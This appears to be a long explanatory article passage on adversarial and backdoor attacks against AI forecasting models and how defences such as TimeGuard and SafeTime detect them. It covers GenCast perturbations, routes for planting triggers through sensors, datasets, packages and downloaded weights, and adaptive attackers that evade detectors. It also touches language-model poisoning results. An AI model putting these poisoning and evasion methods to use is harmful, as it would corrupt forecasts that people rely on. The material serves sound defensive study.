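They attacked GenCast, a Google model that was then the most accurate available for medium-range forecasts. Before GenCast runs, a step called data assimilation combines the observations with an earlier short-range forecast to estimate the weather at every point on a global grid. The version tested has 65,160 grid points and more than five million values. GenCast takes two of these grids, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one, then repeats the process to forecast further ahead.

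The attack happens at forecast time. The attacker knows GenCast's design and parameters, which is realistic because leading weather models are often public. They add a small disturbance to both grids, adjusted to push the forecast towards the weather they want. GenCast starts each forecast from random noise, so the attacker must find a disturbance that works whatever the noise is.

Imgrund and colleagues reasoned that each of about 100 satellites contributes more than 1% of the observation error on average. To be conservative, they limited the attacker's disturbance to 0.25% of the typical error in the short-range forecast. They tried to make GenCast predict extreme weather at 100 populated places, two days after random dates in 2022. They counted roughly the top 1% of departures from normal conditions as extreme.

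| | Disturbance needed for an extreme | Average change at the 0.25% limit | Attacks detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain and snow over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

They could also hide real events. In a test on Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast showed the storm raining itself out over the sea. In another test, they moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. When they tried to hide part of the 2006 European heat wave, the forecast became suspiciously cold, at 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

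In the paper's experiments, the attacker adjusts over ten million values across the whole grid by tiny amounts, in a precisely calculated pattern. The reported percentages measure the strength of this disturbance. The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite's data, which is easy to misread as the share of values changed.

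A satellite operator can't write that pattern into the grid directly. A polar-orbiting satellite passes over almost everywhere about twice a day, so global reach is plausible, but its measurements are assimilated along with everyone else's. The attacker would have to work out which false measurements would produce the right grid. They would also need to know the grid in advance, although it depends on observations from other sources that are still arriving. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked the grid and not the observations, but consider their limit strict enough to make the scenario realistic. They expect future models to use observations directly, which would remove much of this difficulty.

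The experiments therefore show that GenCast is extremely sensitive to disturbances no larger than one satellite might cause, but not that someone who controlled a satellite could create the right one. Weather services also issue new forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to keep the deception going until someone acted on a false forecast.

Keeping the model secret would make the attack much harder. Attacks that work only by trying inputs and watching the outputs often need at least a thousand attempts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that a thousand attempts, at one forecast every 12 hours, would take about 500 days.

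The low detection rates come from a single statistical test, which checks whether the grid contains more random variation than it should. The test caught at most about 3% of attacks, even though Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal amount of variation is constant and exactly known. But the test measures only the total amount of variation, not its pattern. They didn't try a test that compared one satellite with others passing over the same area, which might do better.

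Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, restricted the attacker in other ways. They attacked FourCastNet, another AI weather model, also at forecast time and with full knowledge of the model. By altering only surface temperature, one of the model's 20 variables, they could still make a one-day forecast resemble the weather expected four days later. When they altered temperature only over part of South America, the forecast there changed but didn't match the target. They suggest this is because the model mixes in information from surrounding areas, which dilutes a local change.

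The attack was weaker in the regional test, which is closer to what one organisation could do. Global readings of even one variable, such as temperature, come from many countries' instruments, and a national weather service could alter only those from its own territory.

### When more sources make a forecast safer

Extra sources protect a forecast most when they measure the same thing. If an attacker raises the reading of one of ten thermometers in a field by 5 degrees, the average rises by half a degree and the median hardly moves. Using the median also protected Zhang and colleagues' federated model until there were too many fake stations. Weather forecasting is also partly protected, because assimilation weighs each satellite's data against other instruments and the previous forecast. But GenCast's sensitivity shows that averaging isn't enough if the small error that remains can still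 change the forecast a lot.

In many forecasting systems, though, only one source reports each channel. A model might predict tomorrow's electricity demand in town A as 0.5 times today's demand in A plus 0.4 times today's demand in B, because B usually changes first. An attacker at B's utility who adds 10 megawatts to its figures raises the forecast for A by 4 megawatts, even though every reading from A is correct. Adding towns C and D to the system wouldn't help unless the model then relied less on B.

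Correlation between channels can also help the operator detect an attack, since a jump in B alone is suspicious if B normally moves with C and D. The GDN detector checks for such mismatches, but it mostly missed BadTime's trigger. An attacker who can read the other channels can also choose false values that fit them.

More sources also give an attacker more places to break in. Suppose each of a system's 20 sources has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If any one of them is enough to distort the forecast, the system is much less safe than one with a single source. If the attacker needs two particular sources, the chance is 0.02², or 0.04%. If the operator uses a median and the attacker needs 11 of the 20, the chance is negligible.

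These figures assume separate break-ins, so they don't apply if all 20 sources send their readings through the same company.

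## How attackers obtain each kind of access in practice

For the attacks described so far, researchers assume that the attacker already has access. A real attacker has to get it from someone. Some methods take almost no effort but fail within weeks, while others are hard to arrange but could go unnoticed for years.

### Tampering with sensors

In February and early March 2016, officials in Xi'an, China, stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to make the air look cleaner. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that four employees in one district did this 28 times. Their superior had told them to lower the readings by any means, and Chinese environmental officials' appraisals depended on air quality at the time.

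The monitoring station belonged to a national network, and the ministry had hired an outside company to maintain it. Local officials weren't allowed in. According to the judgment summary on InforMEA, an environmental law portal, one of them got hold of the station's key and memorised the password to its monitors while the station was moving to a new site. The court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

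Staff at the national monitoring centre caught them after about a month, when an audit turned up unusually low figures. Comparison with neighbouring stations made the fraud obvious. On the evening of 5 March, the station's reading for coarse particles fell by 41% in three hours, while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14%. By the time of the audit, the centre had already published the false readings live, and the ministry later used them in its rankings of 74 cities.

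Neither account mentions a forecasting model. A model later trained on the published readings could have learned from the false values, but no such effect is documented.

Two Colorado farmers held insurance that paid out when official gauges recorded too little rain, whether or not their grass grew. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, reported in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* that they and others tampered with gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. They covered some with farm equipment, filled others with silicone and cut wires. Both farmers pleaded guilty, served short prison sentences and agreed to pay more than $6.5 million.

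The Colorado Sun describes more than a dozen damaged rain gauges across two states, including one covered with a cake pan. The conspirators sent people to cover gauges just before storms. They had collected about $3 million by the end of June 2017.

Weather service staff noticed that gauges had collected no rain during some storms, but at first they suspected faulty equipment. In 31 years, the official in charge had never seen anyone tamper with a gauge. The investigation developed only when crop insurance investigators, who had seen warning signs in the claims, contacted the weather service. A farmhand alleged that the scheme went back to at least 2010, which would mean it ran far longer than the period covered by the guilty pleas.

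The reports on this case don't mention a forecasting model either. The farmers didn't need one, because the insurance payout depended directly on the reading. Someone who attacks a forecast profits only if another person or machine acts on it, so the profit is less certain.

Both cases show that people will tamper with official sensors repeatedly, and in Colorado a small group did so for months at several sites. They are much weaker evidence that attackers can insert backdoor triggers this way. A covered rain gauge reads zero, and cotton lowers a particle count by an amount that nobody chose. Such tampering could bias a forecast or spoil some training data, but a BackTime or BadTime trigger needs specific values at specific times. To set those values, an attacker would have to send a false signal through the equipment, which neither group did.

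Suspected tampering with a weather sensor in 2026 remains unproven. On 15 April, the temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). It was the second such spike in nine days. Polymarket bets on the two days' temperatures won about $14,000 and $20,000, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

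The French weather service filed a police complaint, and the investigation was still open at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026). Amateur weather watchers and traders spotted the spikes quickly, whatever caused them, and more people watch a sensor that settles bets than watch a traffic detector.

### Getting into the feed

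Someone who can edit readings after they leave the sensor can falsify them more precisely than someone who tampers with the sensor itself using cotton or a cake pan. An employee with the right permissions, or an intruder in the operator's network, could write exact values into many channels at once, and a repair crew would find nothing wrong with the equipment.

Getting this access takes more effort than visiting a rain gauge. The attacker has to get a job or contract that provides it, or break in, and the database may record who changed what. The access lasts until the operator finds the intruder or changes the passwords. A short time may be enough, since BackTime's live trigger takes 20 minutes on traffic data, but the attacker has to have access when a false forecast would be useful.

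An intruder who stays longer could also poison the next training run, because many systems retrain on the readings they have received. Language models that keep learning from user data have a similar weakness. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors and loyalties in AI models, calls this data "semi-public" because users generate it. Users could gradually change a model by giving bad answers "thumbs up" ratings, without breaking into anything. A factory whose electricity use goes into a grid operator's training data has similar access, but only to its own readings.

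### Datasets that other people copy

An attacker who poisons a stored file needs to change only the copy that others download. Several people or groups often handle a forecasting dataset before its users download it. The UCI repository holds electricity readings from 370 customers at 15-minute intervals. Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks*, converted these to hourly figures and kept 321 customers. Later researchers bundled that version with the ETT, weather and exchange-rate files, and many people now download the bundle from a shared online folder.

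Anyone who controls one of these copies can change it, and downstream users receive only the changed version. To check the electricity file against the original, a user would have to repeat the selection and the hourly conversion, which few have a reason to do. The BackTime paper appears to give the wrong source for its weather data, and researchers who misidentify a dataset would probably also miss a careful edit to it.

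An attacker can easily upload a doctored copy of a dataset, but persuading people to use it is harder, so they might prefer to take over the account that hosts a popular copy. Either way, the poisoned data can stay in use for years, because correcting the original doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

However, a poisoned benchmark could end up in many research papers and still reach very few operational systems. *Beyond Immediate Activation* justifies its threat model by pointing to organisations that train private models on public or external data. That does happen, but the popular forecasting datasets are mainly useful for comparing methods. A traffic agency with its own detectors would gain little from training on three months of Californian traffic from 2018.

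Purchased data are closer to what forecasters use in real operations. A utility may buy weather records, or a trading firm may buy prices, from a vendor that sells the same series to other customers, so one dishonest employee at the vendor could tamper with the data they all receive. Vendors also sometimes send out corrected histories, so a customer who finds that last year's figures have changed may not be suspicious. Customers who kept earlier deliveries could list the changes, but would still have to work out which were genuine corrections.

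### Why results from the web and language models don't carry over

The best-known evidence that outsiders can poison training data comes from models that don't do forecasting. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examines image collections that consist mostly of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the collection was made. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, so an attacker can buy those domains and put up different images. The paper calculates that control of 0.01% of the images in one large collection would have cost $60.

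Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its text. An attacker who could predict when a snapshot would copy a page could make a malicious edit just beforehand, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer reversed it minutes later.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

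The cheap methods for poisoning web-scraped datasets don't easily transfer to backdooring a forecasting model with a few hundred false readings. Buying an expired web domain lets an attacker change the content behind a dataset's links, but a forecasting dataset usually contains the numbers themselves. Editing a web page just before a snapshot has a closer parallel, because an attacker could falsify a sensor's readings just before someone archives them. However, most archives don't let the public edit their contents.

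An attacker can add documents to a language model's training text, but a traffic record has exactly one value for each detector at each moment. The attacker therefore has to overwrite real readings with false ones, which must fit with the values before and after them. The trigger is also harder to make distinctive. In text it can be a phrase that normal documents never contain, but in a forecasting attack it is a small movement in ordinary numbers, and similar movements occur by chance with normal traffic after them.

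Even the counts measure different things. Obioma and colleagues' 1% version of BackTime inserts its pattern only 157 times, fewer than 250, but together those insertions change about 185,000 readings.

In the language-model result, the number of poisoned documents required hardly grew with the size of the dataset. If something similar were true of forecasting, a longer training record would offer less protection than one might expect. Obioma and colleagues varied the amount of poison but kept the length of the datasets fixed, so their results don't show whether it is true.

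### Outsourced training and compromised software

Full control of training is usually the hardest access for an outsider to get when the target company trains its own model. A contractor hired to train the model, such as the outside platform in BadTime's scenario, already has that control.

Renting a cloud computer normally exposes a customer less than outsourcing the training, because the customer runs their own code and the provider would have to interfere with the machine to change the training. A managed service that takes a table of past sales and returns a trained model is much closer to the platform described in BadTime, because the customer never sees the training. A contractor hired to train models has access for as long as the contract lasts, and a dishonest employee of the contractor could reach many clients.

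Many services that train forecasting models for clients also produce the forecasts. Such a contractor can change the numbers before sending them, without a trigger or a poisoned model. A backdoor is mainly useful when the model runs on the client's own computers, and the contractor then still has to get the trigger into the client's live feed.

Attackers can gain access without a contract by compromising software packages. A forecasting team may install dozens of packages written by strangers, each of which depends on others. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to language models, which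 stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them.

Neither attack aimed to corrupt a model, but stolen keys can also give an attacker access to the places where a company stores its training data and finished models. The attacker can then choose which kind of access to use. With write access to the model store, for example, they could train a poisoned model elsewhere and replace the real model's weights with the poisoned ones, which *AI Integrity* calls a model swap. In a system that retrains every week, the swapped model might last only a few days.

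An attacker could also hide a backdoor in the training code, as work on blind backdoors demonstrated for images and text. To do this, the attacker would need to take over a maintainer's account or become a maintainer. Code that steals passwords from thousands of machines is usually noticed within hours or days. A small change to a loss function in a forecasting package might go unnoticed for much longer, because it would send no data anywhere and would look like ordinary mathematics. No such change is publicly known.

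### Downloaded weights and forecasting foundation models

Anyone who downloads a trained model is exposed to whatever its trainer did to it. In the first version of the BadTime paper, a second route for the attacker is to release a poisoned model on a public site such as GitHub.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The files contained hidden code that ran when someone loaded them and gave the attacker a connection to that person's computer. This code attacks the computer, and the site can scan for it. But a backdoor in a forecasting model can be entirely in its weights, the millions of numbers that the model learned, and a scanner that looks for malicious code would not find it there.

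Until recently, a downloaded forecasting model was of little use to most people because it had been trained on one particular set of channels. That changed with forecasting foundation models, which are trained on large collections of series from many fields and can forecast series that were not in their training data. Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai all appeared in 2024 with weights that anyone can download. A shop can give one of them its sales history and get a forecast without training anything.

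A shop that uses a pretrained model inherits the developer's data, software and training decisions. An attacker could exploit this without getting inside a developer such as Amazon or Google. They could fine-tune a public model on poisoned data and upload the result as an improved version for, say, electricity forecasting. This would take modest computing power, because the most demanding training is already done.

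Poisoning the original training data would reach more people but give the attacker less control. Moirai's training collection has about 27 billion readings and includes PEMS03. If PEMS03 had contained the half a million false readings from BackTime's standard attack, they would have made up about 0.002% of the collection. That is over ten times the share of poison in the training data of the largest language model that Souly and colleagues tested, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether the attack would work.

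TimesFM's training data include Google search trends and counts of visits to Wikipedia pages. Outsiders can influence both by running searches and visiting pages, although the publishers try to filter out automated traffic.

An attacker who uploads a foundation model doesn't know who will use it, so the trigger has to be a shape that works in any series. BadTime's attacker, by contrast, studies the victim's channels to find the two that matter most. The original versions of Chronos and TimesFM read one channel at a time, so the trigger can't be a pattern spread over a hundred detectors, but the attacker would later have to write to only one channel. A simple shape in a single channel might also occur by accident in some user's data and set off the backdoor.

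Many users fine-tune a released model on their own data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of language-model agents, describes an attack in which the attacker releases weights with a backdoor and a developer unknowingly trains them further. It also describes two other routes to a developer. The attacker can poison the training data, or poison web pages or tools to corrupt the examples that the developer collects from another agent. Further training could weaken a backdoor in a forecasting model or leave it intact, depending on how different the new data are and how long the training lasts.

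### What practitioners report

Most of this describes what attackers could do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveys people who build AI systems about what access outsiders actually have. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of an anonymous questionnaire about one of their projects, and about half had models in production.

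| What practitioners reported | Share of the sample |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders cannot access the training data | 71.6% |
| The training data are public | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can access the training data and submit inputs to the model | 4.7% |
| They fine-tune models made by others | 48.1% |
| They use no models made by others | 24.3% |
| They use open-source code | 88.8% |

The 71.6% figure makes dataset poisoning look harder than it is, because a company can store data securely but still have collected it from an insecure source. Among practitioners whose training data were closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no data from public sources, but about 17% got more than half of their data from public sources.

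Grosse and colleagues also compared practitioners' answers with the amounts of data that researchers alter in published attacks. They looked at 32 backdoor papers, mostly on images, and in 20 of them the attack altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few practitioners got a share in that range from public sources, and most used less, none or much more. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker.

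BackTime's standard attack rewrites about 10% of the readings, which is at the lower end of the range. The criticism applies less to an attacker who prepares the whole file, and so can change as much as they like, than to one who supplies a few of a company's many series.

The 4.7% figure is a poor guide to how many forecasting systems are open to backdoors, because Grosse and colleagues asked whether outsiders could submit inputs to the model. Someone who sends their own data to a forecasting service gets back a forecast about that data, which harms nobody else. To harm someone else, an attacker has to change the readings that the victim's system submits. A traffic agency might let nobody query its model but still depend on equipment in unguarded roadside boxes, where an attacker could tamper with the readings.

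The survey also gives some reason to doubt that control of the dataset is more practical than control of training. Only 6.6% of the practitioners had public training data, while almost half started from a model that someone else had trained. Most model providers are honest, so using a third-party model doesn't necessarily put it under an attacker's control. A malicious provider would also lack some of BadTime's advantages, because it wouldn't have the victim's data. But a company that uses such a model depends on another organisation's training even if it never sends its own data to an outside platform.

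These numbers are rough. Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and 77.1% of the companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. The sample wasn't random, so the margin of error they give, about 6%, is only what a random sample of this size would have. The published percentages cover access by outsiders but not by employees, who carried out the tampering in Xi'an. The survey also didn't report forecasting separately, and it took place before forecasting foundation models were widely available.

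### No confirmed backdoor in a working forecaster

There is no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a deployed forecasting model. The closest thing to official concern comes from space operations. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to study poisoning, which European Space Agency engineers had helped identify as one of the main real threats to the agency's AI systems. The organisers made the competition's backdoored models themselves.

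The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a working backdoor causes just a few bad forecasts at moments the attacker chooses, and operators already see bad forecasts for innocent reasons. Still, the confirmed cases suggest that people who want to profit from false data choose the simplest method that works. When a reading directly decides an insurance claim or an official's appraisal, they can falsify that reading without training a neural network.

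The table compares the routes. A backdoor often takes two of them, one to plant it and one to trigger it.

| Route | Who has it | Cost | How long it lasts | Victims reached | Who might notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor in the field | Local staff, or anyone who can reach the equipment | Cheap materials, repeated visits and the risk of prison | About a month in Xi'an, up to a year in Colorado | Everyone who uses that sensor's readings | Staff who compare nearby stations, repair crews, people with money at stake |
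| Operator's database or live feed | Employees, contractors, intruders | A job with the right permissions, or a break-in | Until the operator finds the intruder or removes the access | Everyone who takes data from that operator | Administrators who check the records of changes |
| Public dataset | Whoever prepares, hosts or re-uploads the file | Almost nothing to upload a copy, more to take over a trusted one | Possibly years, because old copies remain in use | Many researchers, probably few working systems | Users who compare the file with its source |
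| Purchased data | The vendor's staff, or intruders | A job or a break-in | As long as customers keep using the altered history | Potentially all of the vendor's customers | Customers who kept earlier deliveries |
| Outsourced training | The contractor or platform, or intruders there | Little for an insider, a break-in for anyone else | Until the client replaces the model | The contractor's clients | Possibly nobody, if the model forecasts well in ordinary tests |
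| Software package | Its maintainers, or someone who steals their credentials | A stolen account, or long enough as a contributor to gain trust | Hours or days if the code is conspicuous, perhaps much longer if not | Everyone who installs the altered version | Security researchers, or developers who read the code |
| Downloaded weights | The model's developer, or anyone who uploads a modified copy | A modest amount of computing, plus the effort of attracting users | As long as people use that version | Everyone who builds on the model | Users who compare a copy with the developer's original, but only if the original is clean |

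## Which defences each kind of control leaves open

If an attacker only poisons the data, the victim still controls the training and can search the series for signs of tampering, change how the model learns from it, and test or repair the trained model. Of these defences, a victim who hands the training to a dishonest contractor has only testing and repair. In both cases, a victim who runs the deployed system can also check incoming readings before the model uses them.

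### Why older defences fail on poisoned series

Nguyen and colleagues took 13 defences against backdoors in classifiers and adapted them to forecasting. Ten act on the training data, the training run or the finished model, and the other three test each input to a deployed model.

A defence can appear to work just by making the model worse at everything, so they combined clean and triggered error into one score:

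score = ½ · [ 1 + max(0, 1 − P₀/P) − max(0, 1 − C₀/C) ]

P₀ and P are the triggered errors before and after the defence, and C₀ and C are the corresponding clean errors. A defence scores 0.5 if it changes neither error, and 0.75 if it doubles the triggered error without changing the clean error.

The table shows how eight of the ten did against BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over three forecasting networks, with TimeGuard for comparison.

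| Defence | What the defender does | Clean error | Triggered error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 17.6 | 14.2 | |
| Spectral | Removes windows that look unusual inside the network | 18.7 | 15.2 | 0.539 |
| TED | Removes windows whose nearest neighbours change oddly from layer to layer | 18.6 | 14.0 | 0.495 |
| IMS | Searches for trigger-like changes and masks the parts of the network that respond | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.509 |
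| ABL | Finds windows that the model learns suspiciously easily, then makes it unlearn them | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | Separates clean from poisoned windows by their training loss | 19.2 | 15.9 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on clean data | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.594 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that clean data rarely activate, then fine-tunes | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.623 |
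| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor to compete with the attacker's | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.639 |
| TimeGuard | Trains only on parts of the data that look trustworthy | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.808 |

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons for these failures, one of which is dilution. Spectral and TED assess a whole window at once, but BackTime alters only 107 of PEMS03's 358 channels, so most of each window is clean. IMS has the same problem because it searches for a trigger across all the channels together.

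The other reason is that ABL and ESTI rely on poisoned examples having a different loss from clean ones early in training. But in a forecasting model, the two losses became almost the same within a few epochs. Overlapping windows make the losses even harder to tell apart, because many windows contain only part of a planted pattern and are hard to learn.

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and PDB helped somewhat, but all three need data that the defender knows is clean. For fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues supplied clean versions of 5% of the training windows. A victim who suspects the whole dataset may have no such sample. PDB also had an advantage in these tests because the defender knew the length of the attacker's trigger.

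### TimeGuard's pools of trusted data

TimeGuard avoids dilution by assessing each channel in each window separately. If a window contains false values in 107 channels, the model can still learn from the other 251. The defender doesn't need a clean sample or knowledge of the trigger.

Training starts with a small pool of channel-windows (one channel's history and future in one window) that pass two tests. For one test, the defender trains a model to reconstruct each history from its future and selects the 20% of channel-windows whose histories it reconstructs best. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the link the attacker planted from the trigger to the target pattern won't help a model that predicts in the opposite direction.

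For the other test, the defender compares each channel-window with the 20 or 32 most similar ones from the same channel, giving most weight to the few steps on either side of the point where the forecast begins. BackTime's attacker repeatedly plants much the same pattern, so a poisoned channel-window tends to have many near-copies. The defender selects the fifth of channel-windows that least resemble their closest matches.

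The model trains for ten epochs on the channel-windows that passed both tests. Over the next 90 epochs, the defender enlarges the pool from a fifth to half of the data. At each step, the defender lists the channel-windows with the least similar neighbours and adds those that the model predicts best. When Nguyen and colleagues judged whole windows instead of separate channels, almost all of the protection disappeared, and the triggered error fell from 39.3 to 14.9.

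A theorem supports the neighbour test for a simplified forecaster, which predicts by averaging the futures of similar histories. The bound on the backdoor's error shrinks as the poisoned histories become more alike, so an attacker who varies them to escape notice will tend to weaken the attack. The experiments also included an attacker who knows both tests and designs the poison to pass them. Against this attacker, the triggered error after the defence was 30.6, so TimeGuard still helped, but less than before.

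TimeGuard's triggered error of 39.3 against BackTime is close to the 35.62 that Lin and colleagues measured for models trained on clean PEMS03 data, although they used a slightly different set of models. This suggests that TimeGuard removed most of the backdoor. Against a fixed random trigger, the triggered error was higher, at 104.7. A higher error is better for the defence, but this result is harder to interpret because the error measures only how far the forecasts are from the attacker's target. A model that responded to the trigger with a wildly inaccurate forecast could also score well.

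The results were weaker on ETTm1, a set of power grid readings taken every 15 minutes. TimeGuard raised BackTime's triggered error from 0.805 to 1.443 but also raised the clean error by 14%. Its score of 0.652 was barely better than PDB's 0.648, though PDB had the extra help described above.

When BackTime poisoned every channel of PEMS03, TimeGuard's average score was 0.748, but that average includes a near-failure. With a network called SimpleTM, TimeGuard raised the error between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 5.8 to only 13.9, while the error on clean inputs was 19.5. The model therefore still followed the attacker's pattern more closely than it followed real traffic on clean inputs. TimeGuard scored 0.768 in this case because the score measures improvement over a very strong attack.

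Nguyen and colleagues also tested TimeGuard against BadTime in the appendix. They ran BadTime to obtain its trigger, planted that trigger in PEMS03 and trained new models on the poisoned data. TimeGuard raised the average triggered error from 20.9 to 38.1 and lowered the clean error from 21.7 to 19.3. This shows that TimeGuard can cope with the shape and position of BadTime's trigger when the defender runs the training. BadTime assumes that the attacker runs the training, and such an attacker would leave TimeGuard out.

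### What an attacker must leave in the data

Obioma and colleagues' defence, SafeTime, works before training starts. The defender looks for channels with suspicious futures and replaces those futures with estimates. The defender can then train any forecasting model in the usual way.

It relies on a simple fact about learning from examples. When a model minimises squared error, its best forecast after a given history is the average of everything that followed such histories in the training data. Obioma and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies this to backdoors. Let x be a history that ends with the trigger, Y₀ what would naturally have followed it, and Δ the change the attacker made to what followed. The ideal forecast f* then satisfies

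f*(x) − E[ Y₀ | x ] = E[ Δ | x ]

where E[ · | x ] is the average over cases with that history. The trigger shifts the forecast by exactly the average change that the attacker planted.

Suppose traffic normally continues at 100 vehicles per step after a certain kind of history. An attacker plants the trigger in four such histories and follows it with values of 120, 140, 110 and 150. These average 130, so the model learns to forecast 130 when the trigger appears. The attacker can choose any four numbers, but if they average 100, the model forecasts 100 and there is no backdoor.

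An attacker can't hide by making every planted future different, because the plantings must still share a shift in some direction. More plantings also make that shift easier to find. If the individual variations are independent, the uncertainty about the shared shift after 100 plantings is a tenth of what it is after one.

Most of the tested models minimise a different loss from the one the proposition assumes, so the attacker must shift a different kind of average. The proposition also guarantees only that a shift exists, and a small shift could be hard to tell from normal variation. It applies only when the victim trains on the stored series. BadTime's attacker can write false targets into individual windows during training, so the client's copy of the data need not contain any shift.

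### How SafeTime finds and replaces the false futures

Traffic and electricity use repeat every day, so repetition alone isn't suspicious. BackTime's planted patterns have exactly the same shape each time, with a correlation of 1.000 between plantings. A clean stretch of traffic or weather data typically has a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.40 with the same time on the next day, but for electricity use the correlation can reach 0.98.

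SafeTime's defender therefore compares each suspicious moment with the same time of day on other dates:

1. Find moments when a channel, or a group of channels, changes in a way that is unusual for the time of day.
2. Measure how closely the shapes around those moments resemble one another, then repeat the measurement 200 times with each moment moved by a random number of whole days. A daily rush hour looks the same after this shift, but a planted pattern mostly disappears.
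3. Flag the channels where the repetition is much stronger at the original moments. When testing a channel in a group, leave its own data out of the pattern it has to match.
4. Estimate each flagged channel from channels that are not under suspicion, subtract the estimate, and check whether the repeated pattern is still there.
5. Replace every training target in the flagged channels with an estimate from the unflagged ones.

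The histories stay unchanged, triggers included, so the model sees many examples in which ordinary traffic follows the trigger and learns to ignore the trigger. This works even if the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

In the main tests of BackTime and TDBA, SafeTime found 2,759 of the 2,765 attacked channels and wrongly flagged 124 others. BackTime's mean implanted effect fell from 0.644 to 0.013, and TDBA's fell from 0.185 to 0.030. The remaining effects of DEBA-MTS and IFBA were at most 0.051 on FEDformer, but IFBA's was 0.124 on one dataset with iTransformer.

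Replacing the targets also repaired some of the damage to ordinary forecasts. On the electricity data, the average clean error after BackTime's poisoning was 611. SafeTime lowered it to 434, closing about three quarters of the gap to clean-trained models.

Obioma and colleagues ran TimeGuard on the same poisoned data, using its official code and published settings. With TimeGuard in place, the implanted effect was 0.181 for BackTime and 0.211 for TDBA, which was slightly higher than TDBA's effect without any defence. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but they measured whether the trigger moved the forecast towards the target, and a wild forecast is less able to inflate that measure than TimeGuard's own score.

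### Attackers who know about SafeTime

Obioma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how SafeTime works and can run it on each candidate poison. This attacker starts from BackTime's poison and gives the planted futures different shapes while keeping a shared shift. It then checks which channels SafeTime flags and rewrites those again. After six rounds on each of the five datasets, SafeTime still found 351 of the 352 attacked channels. It reduced the poisons' implanted effects from between 0.61 and 0.95 to at most 0.015.

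In another test, the attacker pushed the forecast up when the channel had been rising and down when it had been falling, so the planted shift averaged about zero overall but was consistent for each kind of history. SafeTime again found all but one of the attacked channels. Where the attack worked, SafeTime reduced its effect from between 0.55 and 0.70 to less than 0.05.

The channel that SafeTime missed was one electricity customer. When the attacker restored the other 95 customers' data and poisoned only this one, the implanted effect was 0.565 before the defence and 0.559 after it. Being limited to one of 96 channels is a serious limitation for an attacker who wants to distort forecasts for a whole network. It may be acceptable to one who wants just one forecast to be wrong, though here the attacker could only target whichever customer SafeTime missed.

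Single-channel attacks are generally harder to stop because SafeTime's defender can't look for the same pattern in other channels. SafeTime flagged the right channel in all 15 standard single-channel tests, but the trigger kept some effect. On the electricity data, SafeTime cut the share of forecasts closer to the attacker's target than to the truth from 54% to 13%, while TimeGuard cut it to 0.1%. SafeTime completely missed a poisoned PEMS03 traffic detector when the trigger was smaller and planted fewer times, though the implanted effect was only 0.135 to begin with.

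### When most of the channels are poisoned

SafeTime's most important limit is that it assumes the attacker poisons only a minority of the channels. The defender has to estimate the flagged channels from the others, so if most of the others are also false, the estimates will be wrong.

Obioma and colleagues tested the limit of this assumption by letting BackTime attack half of the channels. SafeTime usually still worked, finding at least 98.8% of the attacked channels and leaving an effect of no more than 0.093. It failed only against a poison built for the PatchTST model on the electricity data, where it found one of 160 attacked channels and left an effect of 0.949.

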